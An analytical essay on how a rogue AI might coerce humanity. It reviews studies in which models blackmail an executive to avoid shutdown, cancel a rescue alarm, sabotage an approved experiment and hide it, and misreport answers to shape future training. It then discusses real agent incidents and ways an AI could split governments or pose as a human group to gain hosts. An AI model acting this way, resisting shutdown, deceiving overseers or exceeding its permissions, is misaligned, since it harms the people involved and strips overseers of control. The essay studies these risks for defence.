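In May 2025 Anthropic described a test of its new model, Claude Opus 4. Willison quotes the description in *Agentic Misalignment*. Testers showed the model emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer carrying out the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

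A month later Anthropic reported similar behaviour in other companies' models, which it called agentic misalignment, meaning that an AI agent deliberately acts against the organization it works for. In the main scenario, a model with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes a model threatening to tell the executive's wife and superiors unless he cancelled the shutdown. Of the 16 models Anthropic tested, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. A few models rarely did so in scenarios adapted for them, with OpenAI's o3 at 9%, its o4-mini at 1%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 12%, according to *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude,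 will resort to blackmail*.

These figures measure only how often the models made threats. The executive never had a chance to refuse, so we don't know how often a model would have exposed him. Carrying out the threat would also have been easier for these models than for an AI with a single devastating weapon. They were about to lose everything anyway and could have exposed the affair with one email, whereas the single-weapon AI would have to kill the people who keep it running.

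Another scenario in the study tested whether models would use brute force instead of coercion. The executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and many models cancelled the alarm that would have brought help.

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was being tested. This suggests tests can make a model look safer than it is. But the researchers didn't control what the model believed, so something else in its reasoning could have led it both to call the situation real and to choose blackmail.

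Critics objected that the scenario left the model few other choices. Anthropic acknowledged this, and also that the prompt made blackmail stand out by putting the important facts close together. Milder responses were still possible, and *Thought Branches* (2025) sorts models' responses to a shutdown scenario into acceptance, professional appeals, deception, whistleblowing, veiled threats and explicit blackmail. But a polite appeal to someone who had already made up his mind was unlikely to work before the deadline. The 96% blackmail rate therefore applies to a model with obvious leverage and few alternatives, and an AI with other options would probably make threats less often.

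Others objected that the models were only playing the part of an evil AI. The harm to the victim is the same either way, as The Next Web (2026) points out, but predicting an AI's behaviour requires knowing what prompts it to play the part. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found some support for the role-playing explanation. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model took the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in science fiction. An AI that had acquired a devastating weapon would be in a situation very similar to those stories.

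### What training has changed

The Next Web reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on Anthropic's agentic misalignment test. That result covers only one company's models, and a model could score zero because it had learned to pass this particular test.

Kutasov and colleagues measured how well different kinds of training carried over to three tests, which gave Claude Sonnet 4 chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its average rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained the values behind its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. A much smaller set worked just as well, even though in its examples a user faced the dilemma and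 the AI only gave advice.

The advice experiment is better evidence than the zero scores. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Opus 4.5. Anthropic did not train its later models on those scenarios, but their training data may have included reports of the test, which was widely covered. Sonnet 4's training data could not have included those reports, and the advice examples did not resemble the test, so the advice training seems to have made the model less likely to do harm in general.

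This is only mildly reassuring about the single-weapon AI, which by definition is misaligned despite whatever training it had. Kutasov and colleagues think the earlier training failed mostly because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, which had not taught it how to behave when it could act for itself. That is worrying because holding a weapon of mass harm would be much further from any model's training than reading a company's email.

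### Acting in secret instead of making threats

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in 14 models from six companies, using only simulated cases. In one scenario, a research agent objected to an experiment that its team had approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Most other models also interfered in some runs, but almost always told the team.

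In one run, Gemini reasoned that if it cancelled the experiment openly, the team would notice and probably restart it. A threat would also have alerted the team. An AI that can get what it wants secretly has little reason to threaten anyone, so the absence of threats is weak evidence of restraint. In a different scenario, Gemini found a confidential personnel file and helped a user blackmail a fellow board member over a vote.

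Lynch and colleagues also found models trying to influence how future models would behave. They showed Claude models transcripts in which another AI had refused instructions on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 85.6% of the time when the prompt said the right answer would be used to train such refusals out of future models. When the prompt said the wrong answer would be used to discourage compliance, the error rate fell to 16.7%. The researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the experiment doesn't show that Claude is generally worse at this than other models. But it does suggest that some AIs already care what happens to later ones. Such an AI might have a reason to carry out a threat even if it wouldn't survive to benefit.

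The researchers looked for failures and adjusted their scenarios to produce them, so these rates are not estimates of how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

### Models as leaders in nuclear crises

Researchers have also had language models play national leaders. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early study in which one model at a time ran eight simulated countries, choosing among 27 actions over a 14-day crisis. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons. In a 2024 comparison, models acted more aggressively than national security experts and were easily swayed by how the crisis was described.

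Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more detailed version for *AI Arms and Influence*. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, against each other and against copies of themselves, as leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose what to do. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and nuclear moves sometimes escalated further by accident.

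| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of games** | | | |
| Made nuclear signals or went further | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic strike or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| **Share of turns** | | | |
| Did roughly what it had announced | 71.7% | 50.0% | 75.3% |
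| Went further than announced | 17.8% | 24.2% | 9.9% |
| Did less than announced | 10.5% | 25.8% | 14.8% |

At least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike in 95% of the games. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice.

Claude and GPT-5.2 did less than they had announced in 10% to 15% of turns, while Gemini did so in about a quarter. These figures cover every turn, including those with only diplomatic protests, so they don't show how often the models carried out nuclear threats. Payne also breaks Claude's turns down by level of escalation, but he appears to sort them by what Claude did, not by what it had threatened. A turn in which Claude threatened a nuclear strike and then sent only ground troops would count as a low-level turn. Claude tended to go further than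 it had announced at the middle levels of escalation, but this doesn't mean that it carried out most of its nuclear threats.

The models did not give in easily. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time, and no model ever chose any of the eight concession options. The mildest action any model chose was returning its forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. If AIs behaved this way in real conflicts, they would be hard to deter as well as quick to threaten.

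GPT-5.2 changed most when the game had a deadline. It was cautious and lost every game against another model when there was no deadline, but won six of eight when there was one. The highest level of escalation it typically reached also rose, from moving nuclear weapons into position to threatening cities. In one game it held back for 18 turns, at one point making a threat it did not fully carry out, then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes on turn 19. Gemini had identified its earlier bluffs and predicted a conventional attack. Officials facing an AI could make the same mistake if they took its past restraint as proof that it would never attack.

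That result supports assuming a higher r for an AI that is about to be deleted than for one left running. But the games with deadlines also had more frightening stories. In one, both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitating meant annihilation. In another, the leader's government faced destruction, and the story included the line "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories.

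The rules also encouraged escalation. Whichever side escalated more gained territory, and threats against cities had much less effect until someone had used a nuclear weapon. In several scenarios, the models were told that a leader who backed down would lose allies or face new challenges. A model playing to win therefore had good reason to escalate and little reason to concede. With only 21 games, the differences between models could also be partly due to chance.

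Even in a perfect wargame, a model playing a president would pursue a goal that the researchers gave it, and it would lose nothing when an imaginary city was destroyed. It might act differently if it were trying to protect its own existence or get something it wanted for itself.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses a game in which only one of two countries has nuclear weapons. That is closer to the single-weapon AI's position, but the game is much less like it in another respect, because launching the weapons destroys the opponent and wins the game. Several of the nine models refused to answer a direct question about whether to launch a strike, but all of them would make the same decision as a move in an academic game. A refusal in conversation is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do when the same choice is presented differently.

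### Real incidents in 2026

At least one real incident in 2026 came close to coercion. In February, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting software Matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent then published an article attacking him by name and accusing him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media. Lynch and colleagues describe the article as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

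If the agent published the article to make Shambaugh accept its code, the coercion was poorly designed, because accepting the code after publication could not prevent the damage. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the maintainers later decided the change wasn't worth making anyway. But the article did hurt him, since about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

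It is also unclear how much of this was the agent's own idea. Shambaugh thought a person might have told it to retaliate. The Decoder reported that the agent's anonymous operator later apologized and said he had neither ordered the article nor read it before it appeared, though he may not have been telling the truth.

During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, another agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to approve it. Alspach (2026) quotes the institute's report of this in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*. Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. This was manipulation more than coercion, because the pressure depended on the maintainer not knowing who was behind it.

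Other incidents looked more like brute force. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report that OpenAI's agents had hacked or tried to break into government and university websites without instructions. An agent that can break into a website doesn't need the site owner's consent. The single-weapon AI can't get years of repairs and new chips by hacking, so it would have more reason than these agents to make threats.

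## Judging whether giving in would end the threat

The estimates so far assume that giving in lowers the chance of an attack, from 30% to 10% in the main example. That drop depends on the AI's assurance that it won't attack if people give in, and people who don't believe this assurance have little reason to comply.

In May 2017, hackers linked to North Korea released WannaCry, a program that locked the files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to unlock them. Victims had no reason to think paying would work, and the hackers made little effort to restore anyone's files. After a week, only about 300 victims had paid, or just over 0.1%. Pauly argues in *The Art of Coercion* that threats between states, too, often fail because the target expects to suffer whether or not it complies.

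Distrust can't explain the whole figure, since some victims must have had backups. Pauly's concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, adds that victims of such attacks are more likely to pay if the ransom is small, if insurance covers it, or if they need the data immediately, as a hospital does. Governments facing a pandemic weapon would be in much the same position as the hospital, and might give in even if they didn't really believe the AI's promise.

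### Why the AI's promise would be weak

The AI is making two promises, that it won't attack people who comply and that it won't make more demands later. The first is fairly believable while the AI depends on human workers, because killing people who are cooperating would gain it nothing, but the second is much harder to believe.

An AI that gets what it wants still has its weapon and can repeat its threat, whereas a kidnapper who releases a hostage can no longer threaten to hurt that person. No court can make the AI keep a deal, and it may have no allies to lose by breaking one. People can't read its intentions, and good behaviour is weak evidence of them. In his interview with Shulman, Patel recalls that Lyndon Johnson spent decades convincing Southern conservatives that he was on their side, then did the opposite of what they expected once he was president. An AI that kept its word while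 it needed human workers might likewise break it once robots could replace them.

Even a sincere threatener can fail to keep its promise, and Pauly describes three ways this happens. First, it may tie several demands to the same punishment, so that meeting one brings no relief. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because its leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue anyway. An AI with one weapon would have to tie all its demands to the same punishment. Second, someone else who can inflict the punishment, such as a second copy of the AI or a human accomplice, may want more. Third, the threatener may learn something from a concession that makes it ask for more. For example, officials who agreed to halt a shutdown might reveal which servers they had been able to reach.

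Having more power can make a coercer's promises harder to believe. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro point out in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a stronger state can more easily make another demand later. They asked 1,028 Americans to imagine a crisis in which China demanded some disputed islands. Respondents who read that China was the stronger power in the region were more likely to expect it to carry out its threat, and less likely to trust it to stop if the United States gave in. The drop in trust was only about half as large as the rise in belief in the threat, so on balance these respondents were more willing to concede.

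Other respondents who read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam were about 13% less willing to resist than those who read that it had pressed Vietnam for more. The single-weapon AI would have no such record. Cebul and colleagues also suggest that more power could backfire on a threatener whose threats people already believe, because it would add little fear and still reduce trust. An AI that had thoroughly proved its weapon might be in that position.

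### Why one concession may lead to another

According to Sechser, Posen (1996) argued in *Military Responses to Refugee Disasters* that giving in to a compellent threat invites further demands, while giving in to a deterrent threat does not. A target that hands something over shows that others can take things from it by threatening it. After the First World War, Britain and France repeatedly made new demands on Germany for reparations, each backed by a new threat of force.

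By this reasoning, a demand to be left alone should be safer to accept than a demand for chips, but only if the AI doesn't grow stronger while people stay away.

In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argues that fear of further demands can lead weak states to defy strong ones. A target that gives in looks easy to push around, so it considers the damage to its reputation when deciding whether to comply. The threatener could make up for this damage by asking for less or offering something in return, but strong states tend to underestimate how much it matters to the target, so they offer too little. Sechser's example is Finland's refusal of Stalin's demands in 1939.

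Later evidence fits this account. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, examined more than 200 threats and found that threateners succeeded more often when something limited their ability to make new threats. Targets resisted more when the threatener was close by, had been aggressive towards them before, or could send forces far from home. Sechser acknowledges that the data can't show that fear of further demands caused the resistance. Cebul and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, which is that the target may refuse because it expects intolerable demands whatever it does, rather than because it hopes to discourage the next one.

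American pressure on Japan in 1941 shows how adding demands can ruin a deal. In Pauly's account, Japan offered significant concessions in August to escape an oil embargo, and President Roosevelt responded with two more conditions. When Japan was again ready to comply in November, he made ten further demands. Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would never end and chose a war they knew they might well lose. Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion can fully explain the decision of such a fanatical government.

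An AI that had learned from human history might avoid Roosevelt's mistake by asking for something small and offering a medical discovery in exchange, as Sechser's theory roughly implies it should. Officials would find the offer tempting, but they could learn little from its generosity about what the AI would demand next.

Haun (2010), in *On Death Ground*, gives reasons to be less pessimistic about a coercer's promises. In 116 crises between great powers and much weaker states from 1918 to 2003, coercion worked slightly more than half the time. Great powers largely overcame distrust by forming coalitions, bringing other great powers into the talks, trading concessions step by step, and making it easier for the target's leaders to back down. Weak states were likely to resist when a demand threatened the survival of the state, its regime or its leader. People might therefore accept an AI's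 early, limited demands even if they would fight over control of the future. But an AI facing all of humanity would have no outside power to vouch for it, so step-by-step trading is the most promising of these methods.

### When the AI grows stronger between demands

Goldstein argues that an AI's growing power would undermine its promises even if both sides knew everything about each other. He imagines humanity and AIs bargaining twice. If they make a deal the first time, the AIs are more likely to win a war by the second, and can demand better terms. People who foresee this may prefer to fight immediately, while their chances are better, and AIs that expect an attack may strike first. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to prevent a similar shift in power.

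Goldstein expects AIs to gain power from more data and computing power, from abilities that appear suddenly, and from AIs improving AIs. A rogue AI cut off from new chips would probably gain power more slowly, which is a good reason to keep it cut off.

Some concessions would themselves give the AI more power. If people let an AI improve itself a little, it becomes a little stronger, so Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement. Giving up the off-switch raises the same problem, and would also take away people's best way to punish the AI for breaking a deal.

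Such bargaining can end badly even without war. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory, where the land each holds now determines its chance of winning a war later. In each round, one state makes a demand. The other can fight now, or concede and have a period of peace but face the next demand from a weaker position.

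If the odds of winning a war change smoothly as land changes hands, the state making demands can always find one that the other prefers to war. If each piece of land changes those odds only a little, the demands shrink and the states eventually settle into a stable balance, but if it changes them a lot, the weaker state concedes piece after piece until it has almost nothing.

The state that loses everything in this model never makes a foolish choice, because its position is already poor and conceding is as good as fighting at each step. Computing power could easily be like the land that makes a large difference. If so, people would have the best chance of resisting at the start.

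### An example with two demands

People can also make the mistake of judging the first demand as if no other would follow. In the main example, the weapon would do damage D, and losing control would be twice as bad. Refusing carries an expected loss of 0.15D, while complying leaves a residual risk worth 0.05D. The AI asks for a modest number of extra chips, which would raise the chance of losing control by three percentage points, ignoring later demands. That adds 0.06D to the expected loss from complying, for a total of 0.11D, so complying looks better than refusing.

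The AI uses the chips to make its weapon more reliable and its robots more useful. The chance that the weapon works rises from 50% to 90%, and the chance that the AI attacks after a refusal rises from 30% to 60%. The AI now demands that people remove its off-switch, which would raise the chance of losing control by 20 percentage points. The expected loss from conceding is 0.4D plus a residual risk of 0.09D, for a total of 0.49D. The expected loss from refusing is 0.54D, so people concede again.

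| Choice | First demand | Second demand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0.15D | 0.15D | 0.30D |
| Concede, then refuse | 0.11D | 0.54D | 0.65D |
| Concede both | 0.11D | 0.49D | 0.60D |

Each concession is the better choice when people make it, yet conceding twice leads to about double the losses of refusing twice. The totals are slightly too high, because an attack after the first demand would prevent the second. Refusing twice keeps losses this low only because the AI gains nothing between the demands. If it would have grown just as strong without the chips, refusing the first demand would not have helped.

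Conceding can be a mistake even if a second demand is unlikely. If the AI is equally likely to make a second demand whether people concede or refuse, giving up the chips is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 12%.

### Which concessions are safer

The safest concessions don't make the AI stronger, and people can hand them over a little at a time, take them back, and check that the AI stays within the agreed limits. The table gives my rough judgment of seven things an AI might ask for.

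| Concession | Can people take it back? | Can they check the limits? | Can they deliver it in stages? | Does it strengthen the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and repairs for servers it already uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | A little |
| A short pause in a shutdown | Yes, if the off-switch still works | Yes | Yes | Depends how it uses the time |
| Money | Rarely | Only partly | Yes | Depends what it buys |
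| More chips at a site people control | Yes, while they control the site | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Permission to improve itself | No | Hardly | With difficulty | Yes, perhaps suddenly |
| Permission to copy itself elsewhere | No | No | No | Yes |
| Removal of the off-switch | Probably not | Yes | Perhaps, site by site | Yes |

Electricity is a good thing to offer because people deliver it continuously and can stop. Letting the AI copy itself is among the worst concessions, since nobody could be sure of finding every copy afterwards. The size of a demand is a poor guide to its danger. Permission to run one copy on a foreign server could be far harder to undo than a payment of a billion dollars, though it sounds like a smaller demand.

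### How to make a deal more reliable

The most direct remedy would be for the AI to hand over or destroy its weapon in return for what it wants. Inspectors could watch the destruction, but they might not know whether the AI had a second weapon or could make another. The AI would also lose its protection, so it would want a believable promise of safety. Before Qaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear program in 2003, he repeatedly sought assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him, but the United States intervened against him in 2011. Pauly notes that Iran still accepted limits on its nuclear program in 2015, so one broken promise doesn't make every later deal impossible.

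The two sides could also trade in small steps. The AI can't surrender part of a single weapon, but it could reveal where the weapon is, then let monitors in, then disable it, with people supplying another month of electricity after each step. Neither side would lose much if the other stopped partway. The last step is the hardest, because afterwards the AI no longer has a weapon to hold people to their side of the deal. An open-ended supply of electricity would at least give the AI a continuing reason to behave.

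Monitors could watch the weapon and count the AI's chips and robots. Goldstein recommends capping increases in AI capabilities to reduce the danger from shifting power. Monitors could check a cap on the number of chips, although better software could still make the AI stronger. The monitors should be people using equipment the AI has never controlled. They could warn that the AI had broken a promise but couldn't punish it, so people would still need a working off-switch.

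### When buying time is the right choice

A deal that won't last can still be worth making if people gain more from the delay than the AI does. Shulman's argument for stalling is strongest in that case.

Suppose a one-month truce would raise the chance of losing control by one percentage point, which adds an expected loss of 0.02D, and leave the usual residual risk of 0.05D. The truce's expected loss is then 0.07D, compared with 0.15D for refusing today. It is better than refusing today only if people can bring the expected loss from refusing next month below 0.08D, roughly half of today's figure.

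If searchers and health agencies reduce the chance that the weapon works from 50% to 20%, the expected harm from refusing next month is 0.06D, and the truce was worthwhile. But if the AI also uses the month to become less dependent on people, and the chance that it attacks after a refusal doubles to 60%, the expected harm from refusing is 0.12D, and people would have done better to refuse at the start.

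The AI could use a truce to make itself self-sufficient, so officials should ask for a freeze on new chips, robots and copies of itself while the truce lasts. If the AI refuses, it probably expects to gain more from the truce than people would.

A truce should also be short, with a fixed end date and a list of what people must achieve by then. Otherwise, officials who have made no progress may renew it simply because refusing has become more frightening.

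## Working out who can concede when humanity is divided

The calculations so far treat humanity as one player that accepts or refuses, but an AI making demands would face separate governments, AI companies, cloud operators that run data centers, and individual leaders. Some could give the AI part of what it wants without asking anyone else, and others could wreck an agreement that everyone else had accepted.

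### Demands that need one party and demands that need everyone

A single willing host could give an AI a building and a power supply, but keeping its servers free from interference would require restraint from everyone who could seize them or cut their power.

| Demand | Who would have to agree | What one refusal does |
|---|---|---|
| A site and a power supply | Any one state | Little, since the AI can ask another |
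| Rented computing power | Any one cloud operator | Little, for the same reason |
| An end to a shutdown | The company and cloud operator involved, and any government that can give them orders | May let the shutdown continue |
| Years of new chips | At least one firm at every step of the supply chain | Stops production if no other firm can do that step |
| No interference anywhere | Everyone able to reach the servers | Breaks the agreement for all |

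Division among humans helps an AI that needs only one of them to host it, but hurts an AI that needs all of them to leave it alone. Suppose 20 governments and companies could each give the AI a site, and each has an independent 5% chance of agreeing. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one agrees is about 64%. Now suppose ten governments must all leave the AI alone, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all ten comply is only about 35%.

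Real governments don't decide independently, because they see much of the same evidence and watch what their allies and rivals do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI can offer something everyone badly wants, such as a cure for a disease. If it can, each of 20 governments has a 50% chance of agreeing, and if it can't, they all refuse. Each government's chance of agreeing is still 5%, but the chance that at least one agrees is about 10%, compared with about 64% if they decided independently.

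The same kind of link makes unanimity more likely. Suppose there is an 85% chance that inspectors find evidence that persuades all ten governments to comply, and that without such evidence each has a one-in-three chance of complying. Each government still has a 90% chance of complying overall, but now all ten comply about 85% of the time.

| How the decisions are linked | At least one of 20 makes a side deal | All ten comply |
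|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 35% |
| Partly linked, as in the examples above | 10% | 85% |
| All decide alike | 5% | 90% |
| Exactly one always breaks ranks | 100% | 0% |

The last row shows an extreme form of rivalry, in which one state always sees an advantage in doing what the others won't. The average number of side deals is one in every row. Linked decisions make it less likely that anyone makes a deal, but if anyone does, many others probably will too. In the partly linked example, about ten parties would typically agree at once if any did.

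Division also changes the sums for a government deciding whether to comply. Suppose the AI treats one refusal as a refusal by everyone. A government that complies then makes an attack less likely only if all the others comply too. If q is the chance that they do, complying is worthwhile only if

wq(r − a)D > c.

If nine other governments are each 90% likely to comply, the chance that all nine do, q, is about 39%, and the largest loss worth accepting falls from 0.1D in the main example to about 0.04D. A government that expects others not to comply has less reason to comply itself, which gives the others less reason to comply.

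### How an AI could exploit the divisions

In the interview with Patel, Shulman describes an AI that approaches countries separately. If the United States and its allies were ahead in AI, it might start with an outcast such as North Korea, or with China or Russia. It would offer technology to help the country catch up, in exchange for workers and a site where it could build robots or server farms under its own control. Shulman accepts that trust would be a problem, but thinks the AI could provide some things that a government could quickly confirm were useful. It could also warn each country that another might take the offer first.

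The AI could combine these offers with threats. It could promise to spare a country that cooperated, or protect that country's people from a disease it had released elsewhere. It could also threaten leaders personally. Shulman suggests that an AI that had broken into enough computer systems might know where a leader was at any time, and could use stolen money and human accomplices to arrange an assassination. A leader willing to risk the country's safety by resisting might still give in to avoid dying that day.

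Shulman cites the Spanish conquest of Mexico as a precedent. The Spaniards had better weapons and could win local battles, but they were far too few to defeat the Aztec empire alone. Groups that resented Aztec rule joined them and supplied the overwhelming majority of the forces that overthrew the empire. The Spanish then gradually subjugated their allies as well. Patel adds the British East India Company, which expanded across India by siding with one kingdom against another.

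The single-weapon AI fits this precedent only partly, because it has no soldiers to win a local battle for anyone. It could still make its allies' forces more effective. Shulman mentions better aiming and piloting, and analysis of sensor data that might locate an enemy's nuclear submarines. He thinks the AI's allies could quickly become too dangerous to attack. Until then, they would risk attack for sheltering an AI that had threatened everyone else.

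Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, but pointed out that the AI could pose as a human group. It might claim to be the yakuza, Japan's organized crime syndicates, looking for a server farm because no cloud company would rent to them.

A government that knew it was dealing with an AI could also have a selfish reason to accept. Suppose a country with 1% of the world's people can get protection from the weapon by giving the AI a site. With the odds in the main example, that protection is worth 0.001D to the country. Suppose the site raises the chance of losing control by four percentage points. If losing control is again twice as bad as the weapon's damage, the expected harm is 0.08D worldwide, but only 0.0008D falls on that country. A government that counted only its own people would gain 0.0002D and accept, leaving everyone else with an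 expected harm of 0.0792D.

### Why states might hold together

In the same example, the rest of the world would lose about 400 times what the host gains, so it could easily outbid the AI with vaccines, technology or money, and could also threaten sanctions. This would work only if other governments heard about the offer in time and the potential host believed their promises. Shulman expects the AI's offers to tempt lagging states most when the great powers distrust one another. Giving those states some access to advanced AI before a crisis would leave a rogue AI with less to offer them.

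Governments also have a strong common interest in refusing. Shulman says the United States, the European Union, Russia and China obviously have an interest in agreeing that AI should not overthrow them all. Spain's allies in Mexico could not foresee what would happen to them, but modern governments can read about it. An AI that no longer needed human workers would have little reason to keep protecting its host.

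These reasons probably make most states unlikely to ally openly with a rogue AI. They do less to prevent a deal that the host doesn't recognize as one, or to stop a frightened leader from acting alone. Companies are another weak point, since a cloud operator could rent servers to the AI's front company without any government noticing.

### Whether the AIs would be divided too

Shulman's scenario assumes that many AIs want to take over and act at the same time, so that none stops another. If 20 AIs knew of the plan and each had an independent 5% chance of warning people, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. But AIs may be much less independent than governments. Copies of the same model would probably reason alike, and models from different companies may have learned from much the same data. If all 20 would make the same choice, the chance of a warning falls to 5%.

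People would have some advantages in recruiting an informer among the plotters. They could offer it money or computing power and back the promise with laws and contracts, whereas the plotters could only trust each other's promises. Only a few people with enough authority would need to support the offer. However, the plotters could promise a large share of the future, which people probably wouldn't match, and it may not occur to anyone to make an offer.

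An informer could also be lying. A rogue AI might accuse a loyal one to get it shut down, and people might not be able to follow the technical argument about which AI was misaligned. They should give most weight to claims they can check for themselves, such as the location of the weapon.

According to Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026), two new hotlines let AI agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Their value in a crisis would depend on whether someone who could act on a report read it quickly.

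### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In spring 2025, RAND began running a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency to explore how American officials might respond to a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

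In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. They had spread through computer systems worldwide, had begun taking over factories, and did not communicate.

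The participants' advice in the first turn depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that might include China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They saw that they could hardly mobilize against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

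An AI could exploit this by making its first attack look like the work of a rival state. Participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots.

In the second turn, every group thought international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI, set up before any crisis so both sides would already be familiar with the problem. They also wanted ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the chaos. Every group wanted to attack the AI but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

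Many participants thought the government would need help from AI companies, because most of the people who understand these systems work there. It would also need companies to shut down particular machines, some of them imported, and to share information about their networks. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need a separate way to talk to one another.

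The exercise is better evidence about confusion at the start of a crisis than about coercion. The AI made no demands, so nobody had to decide whether to concede. All the participants played American officials, so the exercise couldn't test whether China would cooperate. Smith and colleagues also chose a scenario in which the AI had already spread worldwide, which made an effective response look harder than it might be if the AI still depended on a few data centers.

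### What governments have agreed so far

Since the exercise, the United States and China have agreed to set up something like the back channel its participants wanted. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and talks on AI's risks and benefits (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Such communication could matter if an AI tried to make one country's attack look like another's. But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

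In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China channel would let each country alert the other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to share methods for testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

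After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement might make an accidental war less likely, but it doesn't settle how the United States and China would respond to a rogue AI.

A wider agreement looks further off. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). In November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

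None of these announcements appears to commit governments to a joint response if an AI escapes control. Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, finds that very little research covers what to do once an AI is operating outside human control, and proposes a framework for containing it and neutralizing the threat. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* also describes the risk as unaddressed.

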